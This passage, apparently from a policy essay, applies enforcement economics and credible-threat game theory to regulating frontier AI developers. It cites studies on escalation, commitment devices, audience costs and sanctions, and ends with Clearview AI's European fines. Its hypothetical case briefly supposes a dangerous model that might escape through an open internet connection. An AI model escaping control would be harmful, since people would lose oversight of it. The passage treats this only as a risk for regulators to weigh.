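A firm that looks ahead may still comply in the strict group, even though the average fine is too small to justify it in any single period, because a clean inspection can return it to the lenient group. There, inspectors come in one period out of five and the fine is only 50. Suppose a clean inspection gives a firm in the strict group a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, and the firm values each period 10% less than the one before. If it never complies, it stays in the strict group, at a total expected cost of 1,500.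 If it complies whenever it is in the strict group and cheats whenever it is in the lenient one, the total is about 877, so complying pays. If the chance of return is only 10%, with the same inspections and fines, the total cost of complying in the strict group rises to about 1,737, and the firm does better never to comply.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play this game for about $13 each. With the figures above and the 90% chance of return, the students complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% of the time in the lenient group. The model predicts 100% and 0%, so the difference was in the predicted direction but smaller. Students playing for such small sums are weak evidence of how a company's board would act, but the experiment does suggest that people respond to a chance to leave the strict group.

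Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result does not necessarily hold if the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs each firm, and an AI regulator seldom would. *Regulatory Dealing* also offers another possible explanation for what Harrington set out to explain, which is high compliance despite small fines. It proposes that agencies tolerate violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. If regulators are doing that, high compliance with small fines does not show that escalation works.

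A more obvious drawback of this enforcement model for dangerous AI systems is that the firm in the example cheats every time it is in the lenient group. A regulator can tolerate that if the violation is a small amount of excess smoke, but not if it is an open connection between a dangerous AI system and the internet.

### Evidence from American factories

The best field evidence on escalation comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates factories that repeatedly break the rules as high priority violators and imposes high fines on them. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the value of this escalation for the years 2007 to 2013, with a sample of 107,705 factories according to a summary by Figueiredo.

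The researchers could not switch escalation off to test its effect, so they built a model of the regulator and a factory. The factory decides when to invest in equipment that reduces pollution, knowing that its record affects how the EPA will treat it. They used data on real factories' behavior to estimate how costly investment, fines and the high-priority designation were, allowing those costs to differ between factories. They then calculated what the same factories would do if the regulator ignored their records. With fines held constant, the damage from pollution rose by 164%. To hold the damage constant, fines would have to rise by 519%.

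Escalation probably works because it reserves heavy punishment for cases where it can change behaviour. A factory can break a limit through bad luck, so a heavy fine for the first breach punishes unlucky factories as well as careless ones. If the heavy fine applies only to factories that fail to make repairs, most can avoid it, and the regulator seldom has to collect it.

These large effects come from a model, so they are only as reliable as its account of how factories decide. Escalation also suits factories because they stay in place for decades, deal with the same agency throughout, and rarely do irreparable harm with one more violation. A frontier developer may care much less about its future record if it expects one release to put it far ahead of its rivals. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz says that tit-for-tat requires firms to care enough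 about future encounters to give up short-term gains.

Research on water pollution supports fines more than the other sanctions on the ladder. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine cut violations across a US state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants reacted almost as strongly as the plant that paid. Sanctions other than fines had no detectable effect, which suggests that warning letters may not work unless a fine is likely to follow. There are so few frontier AI developers that all of them would hear about a fine on one, so the effect on the others might be at least as strong as it was among the plants.

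Shimshack and Ward (2018) questioned the habit of saving harsh treatment for frequent violators. In their data, an additional sanction prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom broke the rules. This was because threatening these firms took little effort, since regulators rarely had to carry out the threat, and not because the firms were more sensitive to punishment. The finding suggests that a developer's first missed deadline should already carry a penalty. It does not refute Blundell and colleagues, who compared escalation with no escalation.

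None of these studies involves AI developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers and a regulator that has its own escalation ladder. But the experiment varies whether benchmark tests are public or secret, so it provides little evidence about the ladder's effects. The paper describes the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict outcomes.

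### Missing rungs and half-compliance

In practice, ladders of sanctions often have gaps. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, note that some lack the more severe sanctions, while others have mild and severe sanctions but nothing in between. A regulator whose only option after a €600 million fine was to expel the developer from the market would have the second problem. It would have no sensible response to a developer that had paid the fine but closed only one of two faulty connections.

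An organisation that lacks some rungs of the ladder can sometimes rely on another to supply them. After a near-meltdown at an American nuclear plant, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. According to Gunningham and Sinclair, the institute used education, pressure from other operators and increasingly threatening letters, but some plants still did not respond. After five years of frustration, the institute turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The institute was better at the lower rungs, but only the government had the top one, so they had to coordinate. AI developers' industry bodies could work with a government in a similar way, but only if they were willing to report a member.

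A more calculating developer could exploit a complete ladder. Ayres and Braithwaite credit Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin with showing that a firm may do better to hold out and negotiate even when compliance is cheap. In the invented case, suppose persuasion and the warning letter take 30 days each, and the €1.5 billion gain builds up evenly over the 30 weeks a full repair would take. The developer then gains €50 million for each week of delay, or about €430 million before it reaches the first rung that costs it anything.

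Ayres and Braithwaite reply that penalties and inspections should increase as the firm holds out, so that delay stops being profitable. The simplest version is a daily penalty. At €8 million a day, counted from the missed deadline, each day of testing would cost the developer more than the roughly €7 million it was worth. A daily penalty would also fill the gap between a single fine and expulsion, and unlike a single fine, it would keep growing until the developer complied. Checking earlier conduct also helps. Cason and Gangadharan cite tax experiments in which people complied less when an audit led only to future audits than when it also reached back into earlier years. This requires records that an inspector can trust, so the regulator should order the developer on the first day to preserve its logs.

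Half-compliance is harder to stop. A developer might seal its environment when suspension is close, wait for the regulator to step down, and then open a new connection. In Harrington's model this is the best strategy for any firm with middling costs. One answer, which Ayres and Braithwaite quote from the political theorist Robert Goodin, is to "forgive but never forget". The regulator lifts the sanction when the developer complies, but if the developer relapses within, say, two years, the regulator resumes at the rung it had reached. Ayres and Braithwaite reject anything more vindictive, because punishing firms that now obey the law would undermine the regulator's legitimacy.

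Admati and colleagues find that discounts for firms that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase the harm from misconduct by making it more profitable. If the regulator halved its €600 million fine because the developer had appointed a safety committee, the profit from ignoring the warning would rise from €900 million to €1.2 billion. A discount for a real partial repair still makes sense, but only if the remaining sanction exceeds what the developer would gain by leaving the repair unfinished.

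Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, think the pyramid leaves too much out. They want regulators to respond to their own circumstances and performance as well as to how cooperative a firm is. One government department they describe deployed its staff so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections. A ladder doesn't help a regulator that never discovers the violation, or that has only enough lawyers to take one developer to the third rung. This seems right, but it is a reason to budget for the ladder in advance rather than do without one. The regulator should know how many prosecutions it can afford each year before it threatens any.

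### When the danger moves faster than the ladder

The nuclear institute could spend five years on the lower rungs. With a model that might escape next week, even a few months may be too long. Suppose the developer in the invented case keeps testing while the regulator spends 30 days each on persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty and a criminal prosecution. (A real prosecution would take far longer.) If the chance of a disaster is 0.5% a day, the chance of at least one before the regulator reaches suspension is

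1 − 0.995<sup>120</sup> ≈ 45%.

Shorter rungs help a great deal, but how much the regulator needs them depends on the daily risk:

| Time on each of the four rungs | Daily risk of 0.5% | Daily risk of 0.1% | Daily risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 45% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 7 days | 13% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 2% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

A ladder of sanctions would hardly work if each step lasted only one day. The developer could not find the fault in that time, let alone repair it, so the regulator would be punishing it for missing a deadline it had no chance of meeting.

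The regulator could instead suspend the tests first and climb the ladder while they are stopped. At the earlier figure of €50 million a week, a 120-day suspension costs about €860 million. If an escape would do €10 billion of damage and has a 45% chance of happening in that time, the expected damage is €4.5 billion, so suspending is much cheaper. With a daily risk of 0.01%, the expected damage over the same period is only about €120 million, and the regulator should let the tests continue while it argues. The two costs are equal at a daily risk of about 0.07%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, but the regulator may only need to know whether it is closer to 0.5% or 0.01% a day.

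Gunningham and Sinclair accept that a regulator should not work its way up from the bottom of the ladder when there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophe or irreversible loss. They make a second exception for when the regulator has only one chance to influence what a firm does. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fits both exceptions, because no later sanction can bring the weights back once other people have copied them. The sensible first step is therefore to order the developer not to publish the weights until an inspector has reviewed the model.

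Ayres and Braithwaite's method can accommodate starting high on the ladder, though with some strain. They say themselves that persuasion will fail against a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once, and that no strategy is right everywhere. Critiques such as *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* nevertheless describe the method as always starting at the bottom. Starting high would lose some goodwill, but the regulator can limit that loss by publishing in advance which hazards lead straight to suspension, and by treating the suspension as a precaution rather than a punishment. It can still use persuasion about how to fix the hazard, and lift the suspension as soon as the inspector confirms the repair.

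A regulator that starts near the top of the ladder has fewer sanctions left if the developer doesn't comply. If the developer ignores a warning letter, the regulator still has four rungs left, but if it ignores a suspension, the regulator may have only one, which may not stop the tests.

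## What makes a threat believable

A developer will take the harshest sanctions seriously only if it expects the regulator to use them, and these are usually the ones that hurt the regulator most. Users lose a service they like, ministers complain about jobs, and the agency's best lawyers spend two years in court. The developer knows this, so the threat's credibility, or how strongly the developer believes the regulator will carry it out, depends on what the regulator would gain or lose by acting once the deadline has passed.

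### A game with two moves

Suppose the regulator has told the developer to suspend its tests. The developer moves first and either complies or ignores the warning. If it ignores the warning, the regulator either punishes it or backs down. The scores are invented:

| What happens | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| The developer ignores the warning and the regulator punishes | −6 | −7 |
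| The developer ignores the warning and the regulator backs down | +4 | −5 |

The developer gains 4 if it continues testing and isn't punished. Punishment subtracts 10, leaving it with −6. The regulator loses 5 whenever the tests continue, because of the danger. In this game the punishment is a fine that doesn't stop the tests, so a regulator that punishes still loses those 5 points, plus another 2 from the lawsuit and the complaints.

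We can solve the game by starting at the end. Once the developer has ignored the warning, the regulator gets −7 if it punishes and −5 if it backs down, so it backs down. The developer can work this out in advance. It expects 0 if it heeds the warning and +4 if it ignores it, so it ignores it. A bigger fine would not help. Even if punishment left the developer with −60, the regulator would still prefer −5 to −7, and the developer would still ignore the warning.

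A commitment device penalizes a party for backing down from its threat, or makes backing down impossible. If a device lowers the regulator's payoff from backing down by 3 points, the regulator gets −8 for backing down and −7 for punishing, so it would punish a developer that ignored the warning. The developer would then get −6 for ignoring the warning and 0 for complying, so it complies. Both sides end with 0, and the regulator never incurs the penalty because it never backs down. Any penalty above 2 points would have the same effect.

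A different sanction could also solve the problem. If the regulator could order a halt that removed 3 of the 5 points of danger and caused the regulator the same 2 points of trouble, acting would score −4. That is better than backing down, so the regulator would act without any device. When it can choose, the regulator should threaten a sanction it would want to impose anyway.

Real developers are seldom sure what a regulator will do. If *q* is the chance of punishment, ignoring the warning is worth

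−6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 10*q*,

which is less than 0 when *q* is above 0.4. The developer then complies. This is the earlier rule that probability times sanction must exceed the gain, with a sanction of 10 and a gain of 4. The regulator doesn't have to make punishment certain, only likelier than the developer's break-even point. But it can only guess where that point is. If ignoring the warning were worth 8 to the developer instead of 4, and the sanction still took away 10, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 0.8.

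### Best to announce, not best to carry out

The regulator in the game has a problem that economists call time inconsistency. The best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out once other people have made their decisions. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and it could say it will never pay for dams. But people expect the government to protect any houses that exist, so they build there anyway, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

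The mathematics is short. Let *W* be the public's welfare, *s* the severity of the punishment on day 31, and *d* the developer's earlier decision. An official who chooses the punishment on day 31 can no longer affect *d*, and picks the severity at which

∂*W*/∂*s* = 0.

An official who chooses in advance also counts the effect of the expected punishment on the developer:

∂*W*/∂*s* + (∂*W*/∂*d*)(∂*d*/∂*s*) = 0.

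This is a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's condition. The extra term is zero only if the punishment the developer expects doesn't affect its decision, or if that decision affects nobody. In the game, punishing on day 31 loses the regulator 2 points, but if the developer knows beforehand that the regulator is certain to punish, it complies and the regulator gains 5.

Before 1977, as the economist Stanley Fischer explains, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, since an official who was free to choose could always do what the rule would have prescribed. Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion itself changes what people expect, which leaves the official in a worse position on day 31. They insist that the official need not be stupid or evil for this to happen, since making the best available decision every day can still lead to a bad result.

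Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives prudential regulation as one of its three examples of this problem. A government may announce that it will never rescue a reckless bank, but when the bank is about to fail and take others with it, a rescue looks sensible. An AI developer would be in a similar position to that bank if hospitals and tax offices were running its model by the time of the dispute.

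### Ways of binding oneself

Schelling developed the idea of tying one's own hands in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book about the idea, compares it to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Schelling wrote that someone making a threat should "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" to make it as credible as possible. His examples, which are more extreme than the methods available to regulators, include troops stationed abroad whose deaths would force their country to fight, and leaders who seem mad enough to do anything.

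An *automatic rule* takes the decision away from an official who might lose their nerve. In the invented case, a law could say that the developer's permission to test lapses on day 31 unless an inspector has confirmed the repair. Nobody has to decide to punish the developer, and an official who wants to spare it has to do so openly. States have tried this too, most famously with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when an official departs from them. They also recommend making the rules slow to change except in an emergency, and suggest, for example, that new rules for taxes and money take effect only after two years.

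Automatic rules can fail because people still have to apply them. A legislature can repeal the law, and someone has to go to court if the developer keeps testing without permission. Even the American rule for closing banks that have almost no capital lets two agencies agree to wait. Countries have been even warier of automatic responses in war. Reiter finds that no state has tried to make its threats credible by giving a computer the power to launch missiles, not even the Soviet Union with its "Dead Hand" system.

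*Delegation* gives the decision to someone who stands to lose less by punishing. Suppose that 1.5 of the 2 points of trouble that punishing brings come from angry ministers, who could cut the regulator's budget or dismiss its head. An agency protected from ministers would lose 5.5 points by punishing and 5 by backing down. It would still back down, but a second device could change its mind by adding just over half a point to its loss from backing down, instead of just over 2. Many governments let central banks set interest rates partly to keep ministers' pressure out of the decision. Kydland and Prescott's main example is a government that tries to reduce unemployment with a little unexpected inflation. Workers and firms learn to expect it, so prices rise faster but unemployment doesn't fall.

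An agency's independence depends on the rules for its appointments and funding, and a government under enough pressure can change those rules. An agency that isn't bothered by angry ministers may also give too little weight to legitimate complaints, such as those from hospitals that need the model. Delegation also doesn't prevent lobbying of the agency itself.

A regulator that makes a *public promise* puts its reputation at risk. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) treats this as the standard way for political leaders to tie their hands. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers "audience costs", the political damage from breaking their word. A promise costs nothing if it works, which makes it attractive to an agency with a small budget.

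Most leaders leave themselves a way out. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) cites a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment where none had existed. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences". If the other side defied them, they could say that its action was not the kind they had meant, that it had made up for the action with another concession, or that they had already responded in some minor way. A regulator could make the same excuses if it promised to "use all its powers", but not if it promised to impose a fine of €8 million a day from 1 March.

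*Reputation* can make punishing worthwhile even when a single case doesn't justify it. The regulator loses 2 points by punishing now, but gains 5 for each later developer that complies instead of ignoring a warning. If punishing has a 50% chance of making one later developer comply, the regulator gains 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 it loses.

A regulator's concern for its reputation makes its threat believable only if there will be future cases. Suppose everybody knows that there will be exactly ten. In the tenth, the regulator has no reputation left to protect, so it backs down. Everybody can predict this, so punishing the ninth developer achieves nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier case. The threat is more believable in practice because nobody knows which case will be the last or exactly how much punishing a developer would hurt the regulator. Still, there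 are few frontier developers, so there may be few future cases, and the official who has to endure the lawsuit may have left before the next case. Every other developer will also notice if the regulator gives in once.

The remaining device is *costly preparation*. A regulator might hire lawyers and engineers, draft the order, and find other suppliers for the hospitals before the deadline arrives. How much this helps depends on who pays and when. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost to the two that Fearon had described. In the game, a cost of 3 points changes the regulator's scores as follows:

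| Kind of cost | When the regulator pays it | If the developer complies | If the regulator punishes | If the regulator backs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0 | −7 | −5 |
| Tied hands | Only if it backs down | 0 | −7 | −8 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | −3 | −10 | −8 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | −3 | −10 | −8 |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the money back if it punishes | −3 | −7 | −8 |

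Sunk and instalment costs leave the regulator preferring to back down, because they lower its score by 3 points whatever it does. They can only help by showing the developer what kind of regulator it faces. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the regulator is soft, with the scores in the first row, or stubborn, with a score of −8 for backing down. If the developer ignores the regulator, a soft one ends up with −5 and a stubborn one with −7. To be taken seriously, the soft regulator would therefore give up as many as 5 points and the stubborn one as many as 7. Since either would give up 4 points, a regulator has to give up more than 5, say 6, to show that it is stubborn. That leaves it with −6, only one point better than if the developer had ignored it.

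An investigation would be a reducible cost if the regulator paid for it at the start and could charge it to the developer only by imposing a penalty. That changes the decision on day 31 as much as tied hands do, though the regulator loses the money if the developer complies. In Quek's experiments, three of the four kinds of cost made threats more credible only if they were high, but reducible costs helped even when they were low. In the game, a cost below 2 changes nothing, which gives a reason for the general pattern but doesn't explain why low reducible costs helped.

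CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds of signal to AI policy. It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands and licensing requirements as sunk costs. Its examples show how a government could signal its intentions, but not whether a developer would believe them.

The best preparation makes the regulator more willing to carry out its threat. According to Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, mobilising an army sinks costs, because the money is spent whether or not there is a war, and also ties hands, because it makes victory more likely. Similarly, a regulator that has learned how to stop a model without cutting off hospitals can carry out its threat more easily. Slantchev also shows that bluffing remains possible, so preparation does not prove that the regulator will act. A regulator that has prepared this thoroughly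 may also seem intent on punishing the developer even if the developer complies.

### Assurance

The developer also has to believe the assurance that complying will spare it. Developers tend to hear the threat more clearly. Suppose the developer thinks there is a chance *r* that the regulator will punish it even if it complies. Complying is then worth −10*r*, because punishment takes away 10, and ignoring the warning is still worth 4 − 10*q*. The developer complies only if

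*q* − *r* > 0.4.

The threat depends on how much more likely punishment is if the developer refuses than if it complies. A developer that expects to be punished either way does better to refuse and collect its 4 points. A regulator that always punishes refusal but has a 70% chance of punishing compliance too fails the test, because the difference is only 0.3. A regulator that punishes refusal half of the time and never punishes compliance passes, because the difference is 0.5.

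Assurances also suffer from time inconsistency. Once the developer has sealed its environment, the regulator has what it wanted and may be tempted to fine the developer for the original breach or make another demand. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. After something has been invented, the public would be better off if everybody could copy it freely, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon have fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies were holding back investment in the 1970s because they expected price controls later.

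The remedy is to use the same devices to restrain the regulator. The rule that suspends the tests can also end the suspension when the inspector signs. The regulator can promise in writing not to reopen the matter without new evidence, and a court can hold it to that. Kydland and Prescott similarly argue that a majority may want a constitution that limits its own power to seize wealth, because such limits encourage people to save.

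A regulator can promise only what it controls. Even if the 15 states that told OpenAI to stop its tests had all promised to take no further action, California, which had not signed the letter, could still have sued. A developer facing several possible punishers will consider the combined chance that any of them acts after it complies. The party making the demand should therefore bring the others into the agreement, or at least tell the developer which of them it can't speak for.

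### Whether leaders pay for empty threats

Public promises are the easiest of these devices to use, so it matters whether anyone suffers for breaking them. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) describes a confrontation in which two states each wait for the other to give way, and the longer it goes on in public, the more a leader loses by backing down. A leader who is willing to run that risk shows the other side that they are serious. The prospect of that loss can also give a leader who did not originally want to fight a reason to do so. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage, because their voters can remove a leader who bluffs. He also saw a danger that both sides would commit themselves before either realised how determined the other was.

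Developers can also commit themselves in advance. If the developer in the game tells investors that its model will be out in March, it might lose 7 points by complying. It would then choose guaranteed punishment, at −6, and the regulator's commitment device would leave both of them worse off than if the regulator had made no threat.

Experiments mostly support Fearon. In a 2007 survey, Michael Tomz asked people to judge invented presidents, some of whom had made threats and not carried them out. Snyder and Borghard report that respondents disapproved of those presidents whatever they thought of the policy, and gave inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence as their reasons. The target of a threat also has to realise that the leader would lose support at home by backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*.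 Participants read about a foreign country that wanted an American military base removed. In some versions its leader threatened to remove it by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader never made a threat. Participants thought approval among the leader's own people would be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and the difference was about the same for dictatorships as for democracies.

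Snyder and Borghard studied real crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that the public punishes leaders for backing down from threats. Their clearest case is Suez. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its troops back from the canal and let British and French troops in. Egypt refused. The two countries bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but gave up within a week under American financial pressure. By Fearon's theory, the British public should have punished the prime minister, Anthony Eden, severely. Instead, 53% of British respondents approved of his handling of the crisis just after the ceasefire. Eden resigned two months later because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Only 34% of the public had wanted an ultimatum, and the opposition attacked him for using force rather than for stopping.

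Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished President Carter for a weak policy toward Iran and would have done so even if he had made no threats. His case looks like a counterexample because he threatened Iran after students took American diplomats hostage in 1979, failed to free them, and lost the 1980 election. But the polls had turned against him before he made his military threats in April 1980. By January, 58% of respondents wanted stronger action.

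Snyder and Borghard's historical method has a well-known weakness. Leaders who would suffer serious political damage from an empty threat presumably avoid making one, so historians can study only the cases where the damage was small. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* uses this point to argue for experiments. Snyder and Borghard reply that the theory requires leaders to take a real risk, and that some of them do get caught. They also object, fairly, that a survey tells people about the broken promise, whereas in real life they may have forgotten it or never heard of it. Another experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, found that the political damage was much smaller when the president could point to new information.

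The evidence from other cases is mixed. Albert Wolf thinks that unfulfilled threats during the 2006 Lebanon war helped bring down Ehud Olmert's government in Israel, but notes that the American public largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" over Syria's chemical weapons.

The two bodies of evidence are fairly easy to reconcile. People dislike a broken threat when somebody draws their attention to it, but they care more about whether they wanted the threat carried out. An AI regulator should therefore expect little help from the public if the developer's product is popular and the danger is hard to picture. If people are already angry about the product, a public deadline may be worth the required 2 points, especially if a newspaper or an opposition party is tracking it. A law that lets an outsider take the regulator to court for missing its own deadline would be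 more dependable because it wouldn't rely on public anger.

A recent replication suggests that public promises are even less useful for assurances. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which had not yet been peer-reviewed, repeated an earlier experiment and again found that people punish leaders who promise to fight and then don't. But people did not punish leaders who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. If voters treat regulators the same way, they would not punish a regulator that promised leniency and then fined the developer, so the developer should ask for a promise that a court can enforce.

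### When the warning may be wrong

Committing in advance to punish a developer that ignores a warning looks reckless if the warning might be mistaken, because the regulator would then have to punish a developer that was right. On questions of war, states nearly always heed this objection. Reiter argues that they fear being dragged into "the wrong war", so they avoid tying their hands and put loopholes into their alliance treaties. He thinks they would rather sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. As he notes, Fearon recommended tying hands instead, even though it makes war more likely.

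Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war and expects people to bind themselves more readily where inflexibility costs less. A wrongly imposed fine is a serious matter, but the regulator can pay it back. How much binding is sensible depends on how often warnings are wrong. Suppose that an unbound regulator loses 5 points on every sound warning, because the developer ignores it, and nothing on a mistaken one. A bound regulator loses nothing on a sound warning, but each mistaken one costs 20, because a company halts useful work or pays a fine that it did not deserve. If *m* is the share of warnings that are mistaken, binding is better when

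20*m* < 5(1 − *m*),

or when *m* is below 20%. An agency with good evidence might manage that. One that issued warnings on the basis of a hunch would probably not.

A review clause, which lets the regulator withdraw a demand shown to be wrong, raises the share of warnings that can be wrong before binding stops being worthwhile. If a review catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the average loss from a mistaken warning falls from 20 to 5, and binding is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of the warnings are wrong. The Reagan administration once backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet fighter planes it was worried about were not being sent, and it would have been absurd to carry on for the sake of consistency.

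A review clause could become a way out for every developer. In the game, a developer with no good excuse will still comply if the chance of punishment is above 0.4, so a review could wrongly spare such developers up to about half the time without ruining the threat. A review would also reduce the chance of punishing a developer that had complied, which strengthens the assurance. But the regulator doesn't know the developer's break-even point, so it should leave a generous margin.

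Whether the clause helps depends on its details. Someone other than the official who faces the pressure should conduct the review, and only new evidence about the hazard or the repair should count. A promise by the developer to do better on something else should not count, and neither should a small gesture that the regulator can call a punishment. Above all, the sanction should take effect if the review doesn't finish in time, because otherwise the developer would have a reason to delay the review.

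The regulator can also bind itself to a process instead of an outcome. It might promise to inspect by day 35, publish what the inspector found, and announce a decision with reasons by day 40, while remaining free to decide that no punishment is needed. This is close to the guided discretion that Mehta borrows from banking. This approach suits cases where the facts are disputed, because nobody has to predict what the evidence will show. The regulator can still back down, but to do so it has to sign a public statement that the environment is safe, which would be very embarrassing if the model escaped the following month.

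The strength of this device depends on whether the downside of signing outweighs the 2 points that the regulator saves by giving in. An official who expects to leave before anything goes wrong may sign willingly. A process also needs deadlines, as the Federal Reserve's slow escalation against Silicon Valley Bank showed.

The two approaches work best on different parts of the response. Suspending the tests can be automatic, because the regulator can lift the suspension within a day if the warning turns out to be wrong. A fine that depends on whether the developer acted in good faith should wait for the published findings. Withdrawing a product that hospitals rely on could harm patients before anyone noticed that the warning was wrong, so the regulator should commit in advance only to a date for deciding whether to withdraw it.

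## How threats fail when nothing stands behind them

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state threatened another with force to make it change course. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41.4%).

### How often threats and sanctions succeed

Sechser included a threat only if it made an explicit demand for a material change and threatened military action. Truman's threat to stop supplying the French army would not qualify, because he didn't threaten force. Sechser left out threats made during a war, and vague ones that a target might defy only because it misunderstood them. He kept probable bluffs, since nobody could be sure at the time that they were bluffs. He counted a threat as a failure if the target met only some of the demands, so a looser definition of success would give a higher success rate. Few of the threats had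 an explicit deadline, and the article does not test whether Schelling was right to insist on one.

Some of the differences between the threats are surprising:

| Feature of the threat or of the state making it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher military spending than the target | 36.2% | 59.6% |
| Nuclear weapons, against a target that had none | 18.2% | 45.8% |
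| Democratic government | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Troop movements or another show of force | 50.0% | 12.5% |

Strong states did worse than weak ones. Sechser thinks this is because giving in to a strong state damages the target's reputation more, which gives the target more reason to stand firm. Similarly, the developer fears that the regulator will be back with a second demand next month. Other researchers dispute the nuclear figure. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, and Sechser himself cites a study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal in which states with nuclear superiority tended to win crises more often.

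The last row matters most for anyone planning a threat. States that moved troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded in 81 of 162 cases (50%), compared with 6 of 48 (12.5%) for states that only made verbal threats. But states that mean their threats are more likely to mobilise, so their seriousness may explain some of the difference. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these cannot replace an analysis that adjusts for other causes.

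The success rate of economic sanctions depends even more on how researchers define success. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and called the case a success if the product was 9 or more. A partial result with a modest contribution from sanctions could therefore count as a success. Their later edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007), draws on 174 case studies.

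The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes, or 4% of all the cases. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he found that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, and that in eight the target never made the concessions. He excluded six more as trade disputes and thought the remaining three were too unclear to count. Elliott defended the original figures in an exchange that continued with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The political scientist David Baldwin considers whether the two sides of the wider debate are talking about different things. A government choosing a policy wants to know whether sanctions are better than the alternatives, and they may still be the best option available even if they usually fail.

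Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force. That question matters less to a regulator, which would normally have a court order behind its fine. For a regulator that has only the fine, Pape's success rate is the more relevant warning. Neither success rate is a forecast for AI companies, which have no armies and usually obey courts. Both rates may also leave out threats that worked so early and quietly that nobody recorded a dispute.

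### Clearview AI's European fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Several European data-protection authorities told it to stop collecting pictures of people in their countries and to delete the ones it had.

France's authority, the CNIL, escalated in steps against Clearview. In November 2021 it sent a formal notice giving the company two months to comply, and Clearview did not reply. In October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million, repeated the demand, and gave it another two months before a penalty of €100,000 per day would begin. In April 2023 it added €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of that penalty. A daily penalty is supposed to make delay unprofitable, but it has no effect on a company that doesn't intend to pay.

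The other authorities did no better:

| Authority | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, early 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023. A higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million | No known payment, and €5.2 million more in 2023 |
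| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | No known payment, and the threat of up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

The EU fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU data-protection law does not apply to it. The authorities reply that the law covers foreign companies that monitor people in Europe. They may well be right, but Clearview has no known assets in Europe to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties.

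The Dutch authority therefore turned to Clearview's directors. When it announced its fine, it said it was investigating whether it could hold these directors personally liable for knowing about the violations and failing to stop them. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The complaint may not lead to a conviction, but the risk of one could matter to managers who want to travel to Europe, even though the company can do without Europe.

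Clearview did give way when an Illinois court could have enforced a judgment against it. In May 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois privacy law, and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. The comparison isn't exact, because that was a smaller demand than deleting every European face.

### The Syrian red line

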